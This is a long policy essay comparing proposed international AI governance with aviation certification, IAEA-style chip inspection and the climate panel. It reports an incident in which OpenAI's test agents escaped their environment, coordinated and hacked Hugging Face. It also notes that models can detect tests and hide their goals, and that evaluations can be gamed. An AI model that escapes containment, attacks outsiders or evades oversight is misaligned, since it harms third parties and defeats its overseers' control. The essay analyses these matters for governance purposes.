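| The chatbot company | Customers in member countries | Customers at home and in non-member countries |
| Local data centres | New chips | The chips they already own |
| Local manufacturers that design products with the chatbot | Sales to member countries, until they switch to a certified model | Sales elsewhere |
| Hospitals and other local users | Advanced foreign models and cloud services | Local models, and any they can download |
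| Chip and AI companies in member countries | One mid-sized market | The rest of their business |

The company has a strong reason to press its government for a better regulator or to move to a certified country, and either would serve the scheme's purpose. But the hospitals did nothing wrong, and losing the best models could leave them more exposed to hackers. FATF has a similar problem with Myanmar, where it has warned that extra checks should not disrupt humanitarian aid or money migrants send home.

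Penalties also do little to help a government that cannot find qualified examiners. Kyrgyzstan's airlines spent 20 years on the EU's banned list. The 2023 proposal would let the international body monitor companies for any government that asked, which would be cheaper for a small country than building its own agency.

### Reporting accidents without blame

Supporters of an "ICAO for AI" also want to copy how aviation learns from mistakes. In the United States, pilots can report errors to NASA, which removes their names before it shares the reports. The FAA generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reports it within ten days. Regroup Playbook argues that similar protection would encourage AI companies to be open about failures, and that common categories for those failures would let countries compare them. The proposal would keep aviation's exceptions for serious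 misconduct.

The main AI reporting rules in force in 2026 penalize developers for failing to report incidents but do not offer this kind of immunity. Since August 2025, EU law has required developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents to the European Commission. A California law in force since January 2026 gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or injury, although the law also covers some cases in which a model deceives its developer. The law would therefore exclude many near misses, although near-miss reports are among the most useful in aviation. Mandatory reporting to the US Congress was still only a possibility after the November elections, according to Wiblin's *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI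 disaster*.

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped their test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Fortune's *OpenAI's reports on its AI agents' attack on Hugging Face* (2026), more than 1,200 of OpenAI's agents coordinated on an improvised message board, over 700 took part in the attack, and OpenAI took a week to notice. OpenAI wrote one report and enlisted two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to write another on part of the incident. After an air crash, by contrast, a government leads the inquiry, and the manufacturer does not choose the investigators.

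The week's delay is harder to fix with a reporting rule, because a developer may not know what its agents have done, whereas everyone knows when an airliner has crashed. An AI scheme would have to require companies to keep records and monitor for problems, as well as report them.

Immunity might also do less for a company than for a pilot, who mainly fears losing a licence, because a company also worries about customers, investors and lawsuits. Some disclosures may help sales, though. Fortune's *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* (2026) describes the admission that a model had hacked a company by itself as partly a subtle boast. Protecting individual engineers who report problems would be closer to what aviation does.

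### Are there standards to certify against?

Before regulators approve a new airliner, its manufacturer must show that the wing can bear one and a half times the greatest load expected in service. Engineers have no such calculation for an AI model. Toner (2026), a former OpenAI board member, wrote after the Hugging Face attack that the world's best scientists and engineers still did not know how to prevent a similar one.

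Nine of the twelve leading AI companies have set thresholds at which a model requires extra caution, but they share no benchmark, according to The Korea Times' *AI race needs a brake pedal* (2026). The Atlantic Council's *Want AI you can trust?* says that governments, companies and researchers keep developing their own testing methods, which makes results hard to compare. A certificate issued in 2026 could therefore show that a country makes its developers run certain tests, but not that a model that passed them was safe. Aviation has far better tests, and the 737 MAX passed them despite being unsafe.

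Supporters can reply that many useful standards do not depend on understanding why a model misbehaves. An auditor can check whether a developer guards its models against theft, reports incidents and can shut down its agents. Aviation regulation also began before aircraft engineering was mature. The Paris Convention of 1919 provided for airworthiness certificates, 35 years before metal fatigue in pressurised cabins destroyed two Comet airliners.

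This is a good reason to start with modest standards. But aviation became safer by investigating crashes, each of which killed a limited number of people. The same approach could work for AI failures of that size. It would not help with a first accident too large to recover from, which many supporters of AI regulation fear most.

Airlines also had stronger reasons than AI developers to improve safety, even without regulation. Pilots die with their passengers, and travellers avoid an airline that crashes. AI developers can harm bystanders, as OpenAI's test harmed Hugging Face, and their customers may not leave when someone else is hurt. Trager and colleagues propose combining licences with laws that make developers pay for harm, which would give developers some of the incentive they lack.

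### Can a border stop a model?

When the EU bans an airline, airports can turn away its aircraft. A model is harder to block, especially if the developer publishes it for anyone to download instead of running it only on its own computers.

A developer's home government can cut off a model that runs on the developer's computers. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to provide its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models to any foreign person. Both models went offline worldwide for 18 days, according to *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026). *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance* (Froman) reports that the order also covered foreigners inside the United States. Blocking foreign internet addresses would therefore not have been enough to comply.

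An importing government has less control. It can block payments and forbid its companies to buy access, but some people will get around the ban.

Nobody can recall a published model once people have copied it. OpenRouter is a service that passes users' requests to many companies' models. According to *Lawfare*, published Chinese models grew from less than 2% of OpenRouter's traffic in late 2024 to about 61% of usage among its top models in 2026. OpenRouter attracts developers who like to compare models, so the figure overstates their share of the whole market. *Lawfare* suggests that American attempts to keep technology from China may have sped up this growth.

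A ban on goods made with uncertified AI would be harder still to enforce, because a customs officer cannot tell which model was used to design a car part. The 2023 proposal cites certified timber, which also looks like any other timber and is tracked through records at each stage of the supply chain. Large companies would probably keep such records to avoid losing sales, but someone running a downloaded model on their own machine would not, and no provider of computing power would see that use.

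For published models, the home regulator's decision before release is the one that matters. A badly supervised airline mostly endangers its own passengers, but a country that allows the release of a dangerous model puts everyone at risk.

### Could anyone shut out the United States or China?

The United States has roughly 75% of the world's AI computing capacity, China has 15% and the EU has about 5%, according to *The Korea Times*. In the earlier example, country B gave up trade worth 3 to protect trade worth 10. If the failing country were the United States, B's trade with it might be worth 30, so B would give up its certificate instead, and so would most other members. The EU's 2012 carbon charge on foreign airlines failed for a similar reason.

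In 1944 American airlines needed other countries' airports, so the United States had to bargain. It has less reason to bargain over AI, because its AI companies want foreign customers but can train models without them. Trager and colleagues noted a similar difficulty in 2023, writing that the great powers shared interests in aviation and nuclear power but have diverging interests in AI.

Neither government looks ready to accept outside audits. President Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, has said that the United States "totally" rejects centralised international control of AI, according to Nonzero's *Trump's Dangerous AI Nationalism*. In September 2026 Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president, as quoted in Lagardien's *China can reel in the runaway world* (2026). China says it wants international rules but has announced its own 38-country organisation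 for AI cooperation, according to Perfil's *El lastre geopolítico de la gobernanza de la IA*. Threats over chips may not influence Beijing much either. China Focus' *The Window Before the Workarounds* argues that American export controls convinced Chinese officials that they should not rely on any other power.

Trager is more hopeful. He would give both countries permanent seats in a core group that decides by consensus, but would not exempt them from the rules. They might join to make their AI easier to sell abroad, and other countries that supply the chip industry could press them to join. The Netherlands makes the machines that print advanced chips, Germany supplies the optics, South Korea makes memory, and Japan and Taiwan provide materials. According to the Bulgarian summary, Trump said in November that he and Xi Jinping had agreed to introduce joint safeguards.

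The suppliers have leverage, but South Korea, Japan and Taiwan depend on the United States for their security and would be unlikely to use that leverage against it. Requiring consensus would also let either power block its own listing, much as the veto that Baruch disliked protects the permanent members of the Security Council. Trager accepts that the system could not detect secret government projects unless it tracked chips and inspected sites.

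He also thinks the body would be worth starting without the two powers, because their companies would follow its rules to keep customers in Europe, India, Japan and the Gulf. Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr make a similar case, according to PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026). They want countries such as India, Brazil and the EU's members to require pre-release tests and independent audits from any company that wants access to their combined markets.

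This is the most promising version of the idea, because a company can comply even when its government refuses to. American technology companies changed their privacy policies to keep their European customers after the EU tightened its rules in 2016. But one of the two models that attacked Hugging Face was not yet on the market, so to prevent another such attack, the buyers' rules would have to cover how a company runs its own experiments, just as the EU can ban an airline for poor maintenance at its home base.

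## Could AI be inspected the way nuclear material is?

IAEA inspectors concentrate on uranium and plutonium because no country can make a nuclear bomb without one of them, and both are hard to produce in the form a bomb requires. Advanced AI chips have some of the same properties. They are physical objects that can cost tens of thousands of dollars each, and developers need thousands of them to train a frontier model. Few companies can make them. Belfield (2024) points out in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that each item on the main export-control list for dual-use nuclear equipment has between six and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in making AI chips depend on one to three companies.

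Inspectors could probably count the chips in a large data centre at least as accurately as they count nuclear fuel. It would be much harder to agree on how much computing is dangerous, and harder still to make the United States or China stop.

### From the chip factory to the penalty

Belfield, a researcher at Cambridge, proposes two linked institutions. An International AI Agency, modelled on the IAEA, would set safety standards, monitor companies and data centres, and help spread the benefits of AI. A Secure Chips Agreement, modelled on the NPT, would bar members from selling large quantities of the most advanced chips to any country that did not meet the agency's standards. Belfield's agency could eventually send its own inspectors into data centres, whereas under the aviation-style proposals an international body would audit governments.

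Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, works out in more detail how inspectors could keep track of chips. Baker did most of the research as a contractor for OpenAI's policy team, and presents the system as a test of what is feasible, not as a recommendation. A scheme that combines the two papers would work like this:

1. Factories give every advanced AI chip a unique number and enter it in a registry. Each owner reports when it sells or moves a chip. Inspectors monitor the factories' exits and their purchases of materials for signs of unreported production.
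2. Governments declare their data centres. Advanced chips may be only in a declared data centre, factory, warehouse or scrapping plant, or on their way between them, so a large number of chips anywhere else is a violation whatever their purpose.
3. A developer that plans a training run above a set size tells its regulator beforehand and explains why the run would be safe. Outside experts test the model during and after training. Auditors also send mathematical puzzles to randomly chosen chips, and a chip that answers too slowly may be busy with an undeclared run.
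4. Inspectors visit data centres at short notice, pick numbers from the registry at random and ask to see those chips. They check them for tampering, look for hidden rooms, and can ask to search suspicious sites elsewhere.
5. If a country breaks the rules, members stop selling it new chips. Chips could also need regular electronic permission to keep working, so that the supplier could disable a stolen batch.

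If a country secretly removed 1,000 of the 100,000 chips in a data centre and inspectors asked to see 300 chosen at random, there would be about a 95% chance that at least one of those would be missing. Inspectors can also count chips one by one, which would avoid the measurement errors that make it hard to account for plutonium at a large reprocessing plant.

But this only shows whether the registered chips are where they should be. Before 1991, inspectors in Iraq could check what the government had declared, and they missed the rest. Baker therefore suggests several overlapping checks for each way of getting chips to a secret site, such as underreporting a factory's output or pretending to scrap old chips.

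Baker estimates that inspections of the largest data centres would cost about the same as nuclear inspections, or less. The chips are a bigger problem, because they would need built-in features that are hard to disable and do not reveal what the owner is doing. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Brundage, 2025) identifies six largely independent ways to check large-scale AI work. One relies on security features inside chips, two on separate devices attached to them, and three on people, including whistleblowers. Brundage concludes that states could eventually verify compliance, but only after significant research progress.

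Baker advises starting with a limited system and expanding it, as governments did with nuclear inspections. The first IAEA safeguards covered only small reactors, and the United States and the Soviet Union inspected each other's medium-range missiles before their long-range ones. The advice is sensible, but expanding IAEA safeguards took more than thirty years and required the shock of discovering Iraq's secret nuclear weapons program.

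### Where chips differ from uranium

Critics of an IAEA for AI usually start from the differences between AI and nuclear technology. Advocates have an answer to each, though some answers are much better than others.

| | What the nuclear regime relies on | What advocates offer for AI |
|---|---|---|
| **Detection from outside** | Satellites, traces of enrichment, and about 300 sensor stations that listen for nuclear tests | Satellites, purchase records, and tips from spies and employees |
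| **Copying** | Every kilogram has to come from a mine and a plant | Checks before training, and better protection against theft |
| **Better methods** | Bomb designs that still need kilograms of material | Computing thresholds that experts revise regularly |
| **Smuggling** | Export controls, accounts and seals | A chip registry, and chips that confirm their location |
| **Civil use** | A nuclear industry largely separate from the rest of the economy | Rules for only the most advanced chips and the largest data centres |
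| **Private ownership** | Governments that license companies and answer for them | The same, with access to chips as a reward |
| **Secrets** | Escorts, covers over warheads and confidentiality rules | Devices that check a chip's work without revealing the model |

The sensor network detected all six of North Korea's nuclear tests, but training a model produces no comparable signal. A large data centre is easy to see, and Belfield expected that by 2030 one built for a frontier training run might need 5 gigawatts, as much electricity as a city of a million people. But from outside, the building looks much the same whether its chips are training a new model or answering customers' questions.

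Nuclear inspectors have also depended heavily on spies. Baker counts four countries where the IAEA investigated what turned out to be undeclared nuclear facilities. In Syria, North Korea and Iran, it acted mainly on tips from intelligence agencies, and in Iraq it had special powers granted after the Gulf War. An AI inspection agency would need similar help, and the best-informed intelligence agencies would be those of the United States and China, which would each have a motive to accuse the other.

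Advocates have their weakest answer to the fact that AI models, unlike nuclear material, can be copied. Someone who copies a trained model can make as many further copies as they like, which a thief cannot do with a kilogram of plutonium. Belfield replies that inspectors should control the training, which needs expensive equipment, rather than the finished file. This cannot help with models that are already public. At least seven Chinese developers make capable systems that anyone can download, according to CNAS's *Red Lines* (2026), a report from a Washington research institute. Controlling chips would still limit how many copies a thief could run at once, which matters if the danger comes from thousands of AI agents working together.

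AI chip smuggling has been a larger problem than advocates first expected. Belfield wrote in 2024 that most assessments found it relatively small. The next year CNAS estimated that smugglers had taken between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. On 3 December 2026 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, testified that he now believed computers with the company's chips were being smuggled, according to PBS News' *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026).

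One way to check a chip's location is to have a trusted server send it a coded question and time the reply. No signal travels faster than about 300 km in a millisecond, and this one must go there and back, so a chip that answers within 5 milliseconds must be within 750 km of the server. The owner can make the chip seem farther away by delaying the reply, but can't make it seem nearer. The method fails if someone extracts the chip's secret code and puts it in another device close to the server, and it doesn't work for existing chips that lack the feature.

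Belfield's rules would leave phones, laptops and ordinary servers alone, which makes civil use less of an obstacle to inspection. Belfield and colleagues estimated that the chips covered were less than 1% of high-end chips and about one in 400,000 of all chips. The difficulty is inside the data centres, where the same machines may serve a hospital, a bank and an army. Vaynman and Volpe argue, about other technologies, that inspectors are less welcome where they might learn about many unrelated activities.

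Private ownership need not prevent inspections either, since companies run many of the nuclear plants that IAEA inspectors visit. During the NPT negotiations, countries without nuclear weapons feared that inspections would put their companies at a disadvantage. Baker notes that the nuclear powers eased this fear by offering to accept safeguards on their own commercial plants. The offer was mostly symbolic, because the plants that mattered for the treaty were in other countries. For AI, the companies that most need inspecting are in the United States and China, so both countries would have to accept more than symbolic inspections of their own companies.

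Nuclear inspectors have a good record of protecting commercial secrets. Baker quotes an IAEA report that found no substantiated leak of safeguards information since 1970. But a thief could use a stolen AI model at once, whereas someone who learns how a centrifuge is designed still has to build it. A monitoring device with a hidden flaw could therefore harm an AI company far more than a careless inspector could harm a nuclear one. Military secrets raise the trade-off between transparency and security that Coe and Vaynman describe, because a list of declared data centres would also help anyone planning to bomb or sabotage them.

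### What would replace the kilogram?

An IAEA inspector who finds 8 kg of plutonium missing knows that it is roughly enough for one bomb. Cochran and others dispute the exact figure, but a kilogram is the same in every country, and physics sets a minimum amount for a bomb. AI has no comparable unit. Governments have mostly used training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The EU's AI Act sets a threshold of 10²⁵ operations, and a 2023 US executive order, since revoked, set one of 10²⁶.

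The number of chips needed for a training run is easy to estimate from its compute. Suppose a chip can perform 10¹⁵ operations a second, and a developer gets 40% of that in practice. In 100 days the chip performs about 3.5 × 10²¹ operations, so a run of 10²⁶ needs about 29,000 chips. An inspector can make this calculation before training starts, without knowing anything about the model. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, prefer compute as a trigger for this reason, and because tests of a finished model can miss dangers nobody thought to test for.

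A fixed computation threshold becomes less useful over time because developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less computation. Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the computation needed to train a language model to a given level of performance had halved about every eight months. If that continued, a model that took 10²⁶ operations to train when governments set the threshold would soon take far fewer.

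| Time since governments set the threshold | Operations needed for the same performance | Chips needed for a 100-day run |
|---|---|---|
| 0 years | 10²⁶ | 29,000 |
| 2 years | 1.3 × 10²⁵ | 3,600 |
| 4 years | 1.6 × 10²⁴ | 450 |

Even 29,000 chips is only about a fifth of the number CNAS thought smugglers took into China in 2024. A cluster of 450 would draw roughly as much power as 500 American homes and could sit unnoticed in an ordinary office building. Faster chips would further reduce the number needed.

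How much this matters depends on the danger. If the danger is a model that can help someone make a biological weapon, the threshold has to fall as methods improve, and will eventually cover universities and small companies. If governments mainly fear that a rival will get far ahead, the threshold can stay higher, because the rival will still need a very large data centre to do so.

Al Ramiah and colleagues would let an expert panel lower the limit on training compute whenever a model matched an older one's results with less computation. They note that the European Commission can already change the EU's thresholds without Parliament's full approval. But if a company kept a more efficient method secret, the panel would learn of it late. The limit also leaves out computation used after training, when a model may run for hours on one problem.

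On 30 November 2026 OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far their models may exceed human ability, and show that their safeguards are adequate before passing each one. Their suggested yardstick was perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. The idea came from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026).

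As a language model reads a text, it gives a probability to every word that might come next. Perplexity depends on the probabilities *p* that it gave to the *n* words that actually came:

perplexity = (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(−1/*n*)

If a model gives four words in a row probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4, the product of the probabilities is 1/256, and the perplexity is the fourth root of 256, or 4. This means the model predicted the words as well as if it had been choosing each time between four equally likely words. A better model has a lower perplexity.

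Models divide text into pieces of words, and different models divide it differently, which complicates comparisons. If one model divides a text into 100 pieces with a perplexity of 8, and another divides it into 150 pieces with a perplexity of 4, they have predicted the whole text equally well (8¹⁰⁰ and 4¹⁵⁰ are the same number). Inspectors would have to correct for this and use texts that no developer had trained on.

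A limit based on perplexity has a clear advantage over one based on compute, which becomes outdated as training gets more efficient. If a developer learns to train an equally good model with an eighth of the computation, the model's perplexity stays the same.

| | Nuclear material | Training compute | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| **What it measures** | The essential ingredient of a bomb | The effort that goes into training | Skill at predicting text |
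| **Earliest check** | Before anyone builds a bomb | Before training starts | During training |
| **Effect of better methods** | A bomb needs somewhat less material | The same limit allows a more capable model | Little, if the improvement is in predicting text |
| **How to cheat** | Hide some of the material | Hide the run or split it between sites | Make the model do worse on the test |

Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied four days later in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's perplexity figures and offered to collaborate. But he argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable, that companies could easily game it, and that it would push them towards more reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and developers reward it for success. This can make the model much better at programming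 or research without making it any better at predicting text.

Kaplan works for OpenAI's main rival, but he knows the subject well. He led the 2020 study showing that a model's errors in predicting text shrink predictably as training compute grows. The objections are strong. A developer could make a model's predictions slightly worse for the inspectors and undo the change afterwards, whereas the weight of plutonium doesn't depend on who measures it. Perplexity is also a poor guide to how far a model exceeds human ability. Buck Shlegeris and colleagues found in 2022 that people were worse than even small language models at guessing the next word, though those models could do little useful work.

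A measure that is too crude for deciding what to forbid can still be useful for deciding where to send inspectors. An agency could use a compute threshold to choose which training runs to examine, then use a wide range of tests to help judge the model. This arrangement would still work despite some mistakes in the threshold, unlike a treaty that banned everything above a single number.

### Could governments ban superintelligence?

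Some campaigners want governments to ban the most advanced AI rather than inspect it. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at nearly all mental work. The ban would last until scientists broadly agreed that superintelligence could be developed safely and the public strongly supported developing it. The draft treaty *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would have the United States and China lead a coalition that limited the size of training runs and prohibited some kinds of research.

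Al Ramiah and colleagues, one of whom works for the campaign group PauseAI, describe a system for such a halt, which they call a "Compute Pause Button". Chips could be designed to stop after a fixed number of operations until their owner obtained a new licence, or to connect to only a few others, which would prevent anyone from building a large cluster. They acknowledge that some of this hardware is not ready and that governments have not yet shown the will to use it.

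In one respect, a ban on very large training runs would be easier to check than safety standards, because inspectors who found such a run would not have to decide whether it was safe. The Acheson–Lilienthal Report of 1946 made the same argument for letting only an international authority run enrichment plants.

But no test can show that a model is about to become superintelligent, so in practice the treaty would have to ban large amounts of computing and would face all the problems of a falling threshold. Researchers can also discover better methods with few chips, and a ban on research would require inspectors to find out what scientists were thinking about. Vadim Kozyulin, of the Russian foreign ministry's Diplomatic Academy, told Lenta.ru in October 2026 that verifying a comprehensive ban was practically impossible, because the most advanced work may be secret and AI has many users and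 spreads quickly. His claim is too strong for training runs that need tens of thousands of chips, but fair for small ones.

A ban would also make cheating more attractive. A secret project may gain a lead of a few months when everyone is developing AI, but it would have no competitors if everyone else had stopped.

### Who would stop a superpower?

Joint proposals by American and Chinese experts are much more modest. In September 2026 the Brookings Institution published *Advancing human control of military AI*, by Melanie Sisson of Brookings and Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University, who had both taken part in a dialogue that Brookings and Tsinghua University have run since 2019. Sisson argued that only humans should be able to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command systems or vital infrastructure. Jiang wanted a rule against letting AI decide to use nuclear weapons,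 a shared definition of "meaningful human control" and a military hotline for AI incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*.

Despite that headline, these measures have little in common with IAEA safeguards because, as reported, they include no inspectors and no counting of chips. They resemble the arrangements Washington and Moscow made to avoid an accidental war, which worked because neither side wanted such a war. A hotline would let one government tell the other that an AI system had acted without orders, but it might not help if nobody answers. Chinese officials refused American calls when a suspected spy balloon crossed the United States in February 2023. Neither government has endorsed the proposals.

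*The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), from the Center for American Progress, a liberal research institute in Washington, went further and urged the two governments to discuss the speed of AI development itself. An agreement on that would need inspections and a way to respond to violations.

Sceptics think the nuclear analogy fails here. Suppose a secret model is worth 10 to a state, and the other members of a treaty can impose a loss of 20 if they catch it. The state then loses on average by cheating if inspectors have more than a 50% chance of detecting it. If the others can impose a loss of only 4, the state gains by cheating even when it is certain to be caught, so better inspectors would not deter it.

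Belfield's main penalty, the loss of new chips, would be severe for most countries because chips go out of date within a few years. It would be much weaker against the two countries that matter most, the United States and China. The United States designs most of the chips and has been trying to keep the best of them from China since 2022. Belfield presented the Secure Chips Agreement as a way for China to regain access, which is a real incentive, but expected the agency would probably have to begin without China. China is also developing an alternative through Huawei, which makes AI chips, although far fewer than Nvidia, according to Epoch AI's *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (2026).

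The UN Security Council also could not punish either country, since both have a veto. Removing the veto would not make a great power obey, as Acheson and Lippmann objected in 1946. The IAEA has never faced this problem, because the five recognised nuclear powers did not promise to give up their weapons by any date. According to *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Benjamin Boudreaux and colleagues argue that the NPT became possible only once the United States and the Soviet Union were vulnerable to each other and both wanted to keep the bomb from everyone else. They doubt that the leading AI powers will accept a similar agreement until those powers share some idea of what a stable balance in AI would look like.

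The history of missile treaties weakens the sceptics' case, because the United States and the Soviet Union kept several agreements that no outsider could enforce. Each side relied on its ability to build more missiles if the other cheated. Baker's account of the INF Treaty shows how much time a side could have to respond. The United States took about five years to accuse Russia of developing a banned missile, and five years after that Russia had still deployed fewer than 100. The violation ended the treaty but gave Russia no decisive advantage.

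A similar threat to resume development could keep an AI agreement in force if a secret project gained its owner only a small lead. It would fail if 100 days of undetected training could produce a model that helped its owner keep widening its lead, for example by doing AI research itself. The other side would then have to sabotage or bomb the data centre before the training finished. The United States and Israel sabotaged and bombed Iran's enrichment plants, but Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with.

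## Could a scientific panel and national pledges work for AI as they do for climate?

The climate regime requires much less of states than an inspectorate would. Scientists assess the danger, each government decides what to pledge, and others can see whether it keeps its pledge. The UN has already set up a scientific panel for AI, and AI companies have made pledges. The panel works faster than the IPCC and is more independent of governments, but it depends on companies for much of its evidence. The companies' pledges are also much harder to compare and check than pledges to cut emissions.

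### How the IPCC works

Governments decide which reports the IPCC will produce and approve an outline of each one. Hundreds of scientists, whom the IPCC does not pay, then assess published research without doing new studies. Experts and governments comment on the drafts. Finally, government delegates spend about a week going through the summary for policymakers line by line with the authors. The IPCC (2024) calls this step "approval". Governments also "accept" the much longer full report without debating each line.

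Delegates generally cannot change a sentence without the authors' consent, according to *Governmental Approval* (De Pryck and Hulme, 2022). But delegates can press the authors to compromise, and can delete a passage if all the delegates agree. In 2014, delegates nearly deleted a paragraph on climate justice from a summary. The authors threatened to resign, and the two sides reached a deal the next day.

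The line-by-line approval is meant to make it hard for governments to dispute the science later, because they have already agreed to the wording. This has worked only in part. In 2018 the United States approved a summary on the effects of 1.5 °C of warming, but stated for the record that it did not endorse all the findings. At that year's climate conference it joined Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and Russia in refusing to "welcome" the report. Still, many governments later adopted the report's central benchmark, net-zero carbon dioxide emissions by about 2050, as a national target. Campaigners were also pressing for such targets, so it is hard to say how many governments set them because of the IPCC.

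Critics complain that governments tone down the summaries. In 2014 governments fought over a graph of emissions by countries' income and a paragraph on how well the Kyoto Protocol had worked, because both could affect the talks that led to the Paris Agreement. Some of the authors said the result was a summary *by* policymakers. In 2023 the United States, China and Saudi Arabia were among the countries that weakened another summary's message, according to EcoWatch's *How National Negotiators Influenced the Final Text of the Latest IPCC*. Authors may also leave out findings that they expect governments to reject. However, De Pryck and Hulme note that most government comments make the text clearer.

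The process is also slow. The gap between the IPCC's final synthesis reports grew from five years in the early 1990s to nine between 2014 and 2023. By March 2026, governments had failed at five consecutive meetings to agree when to publish the next set of reports, according to Carbon Brief's *IPCC* (2026). Some governments want the reports in time for the 2028 review of progress under the Paris Agreement. Others say this would overburden poorer countries, which have few people to review the drafts, and leave too little time to fill gaps in the research, according to Carbon Brief's *Ongoing failure to agree AR7 timeline is unprecedented in IPCC history*.

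In January 2026 President Trump announced that the United States would leave the IPCC. No treaty governs membership, so leaving means no longer attending meetings, nominating authors or paying. The United States had already missed a plenary session for the first time in March 2025. It had provided about 30% of all voluntary contributions in the IPCC's history, according to Carbon Brief's *Q&A* on the withdrawal. The American government has given up its say over the wording of the reports, but 55 authors from American institutions are still working on the next ones, and universities and charities are helping to pay their travel costs.

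### The UN's panel on AI

The UN General Assembly appointed the 40 members of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in February 2026, from a list drawn up by Secretary-General Guterres. The vote was 117 to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. American allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, as did Russia and China, according to WTOP's *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026). The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* reports that the American delegate called the panel and the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence".

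Like the IPCC, the panel assesses existing research and does not tell governments what to do. It must publish a report every year and can issue short briefs in between. Its mandate excludes military AI, so it cannot assess some of the uses that rival governments fear most.

The AI panel differs from the IPCC mainly in that governments do not approve its text. Members serve for three years in a personal capacity and promise not to take instructions from any government. This independence lets the panel work quickly. It first met in March 2026 and published a preliminary report on 1 July, after one three-day meeting in person and more than 60 online meetings.

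Although the panel is independent of governments, its co-chair Maria Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines, said it was deliberately cautious and included only findings with broad scientific support (*UN warns AI is advancing faster than science and regulation*, The National, 2026). Its independence has not ended suspicion. Ukraine abstained in the vote because it believed that the Russian member helped to manage a leading state-owned bank. *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties* (Ahmed, 2026) reported that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed AI companies it was assessing.

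Governments that never approved the panel's findings can also disown them more easily. But a week of negotiation over the wording will not bind a government that is determined to reject the science. The United States approved every line of the 2018 climate summary and then disowned parts of it. Approval is more useful with undecided governments, and the AI panel has no comparable way to win them over.

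### When the evidence belongs to the companies

Much of the evidence on frontier AI is held by the companies that build it, whereas anyone can add to the evidence on climate change by measuring temperatures. In 2025, private companies produced 91% of notable new models. The preliminary report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) warned that developers largely design their own safety tests and that government experts mostly see only the results developers choose to share. Some models can also detect when they are being tested and may behave differently. A panel that reviews published research will therefore tend to learn about a danger after the developer does, and may never learn about it.

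Evidence about AI also goes out of date quickly. The IPCC stopped accepting new papers for the physical science part of its last assessment about six months before publication, which made little difference because the climate changes slowly. By contrast, the best score on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very hard questions for AI models, rose from 8% to 45% in 16 months. At that rate, a score six months old would be about 14 percentage points too low. The panel calls this an "evidence dilemma" because governments can either act before they have good evidence or wait for it and perhaps act too late.

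Short briefs can partly make up for the slowness of full assessments. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test between May and July 2026, according to Global Issues' *UN panel calls for stronger safeguards as AI agents advance* (2026). That was too late for the panel's July report, but the panel published a brief on the attack on 21 September, far sooner than the IPCC could have done. The immediate lesson was that people had overlooked basic cybersecurity, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026). The more serious concern was that current training methods can lead agents to adopt their own goals and hide what they do. However, much of what outsiders knew about the attack came from OpenAI and the two research groups it had enlisted.

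Governments had already commissioned a similar assessment at the first AI safety summit, at Bletchley Park in England in 2023. More than 100 experts contributed to the latest edition, and 29 countries, the UN, the EU and the OECD (a group of mostly rich countries) each nominated an adviser. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026), the writers had full control over the text.

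| | IPCC | UN panel on AI | International AI Safety Report |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Governments' role** | Choose the topics and approve the summary | Appoint the members | Nominate advisers |
| **Main reports** | Every five to nine years | Every year | About once a year |
| **Subject** | Climate change | Benefits and risks of non-military AI | Abilities, risks and safety of general-purpose AI |

The UN panel covers more subjects, including jobs, languages and children's rights, and the whole General Assembly chose its members. On safety, the two AI reports overlap heavily. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs one and co-chairs the other, and the UN panel cited his earlier report when it described the evidence dilemma. Governments should therefore not treat agreement between the two as independent confirmation. Neither group has a right to see companies' internal records, so having both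 does little to improve access.

### Pledges by companies

Most AI promises comparable to countries' Paris pledges have come from companies. In July 2023, seven of them agreed with the Biden administration to test their models' security and monitor bias and privacy risks, according to the Carnegie Endowment.

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies from North America, Europe, Asia and the Middle East each promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in February 2025, setting out which risks they would consider intolerable. They also promised not to develop or release a model if they could not keep its risks below their own thresholds. As in the Paris Agreement, everyone makes the same kind of promise but chooses how strict to be.

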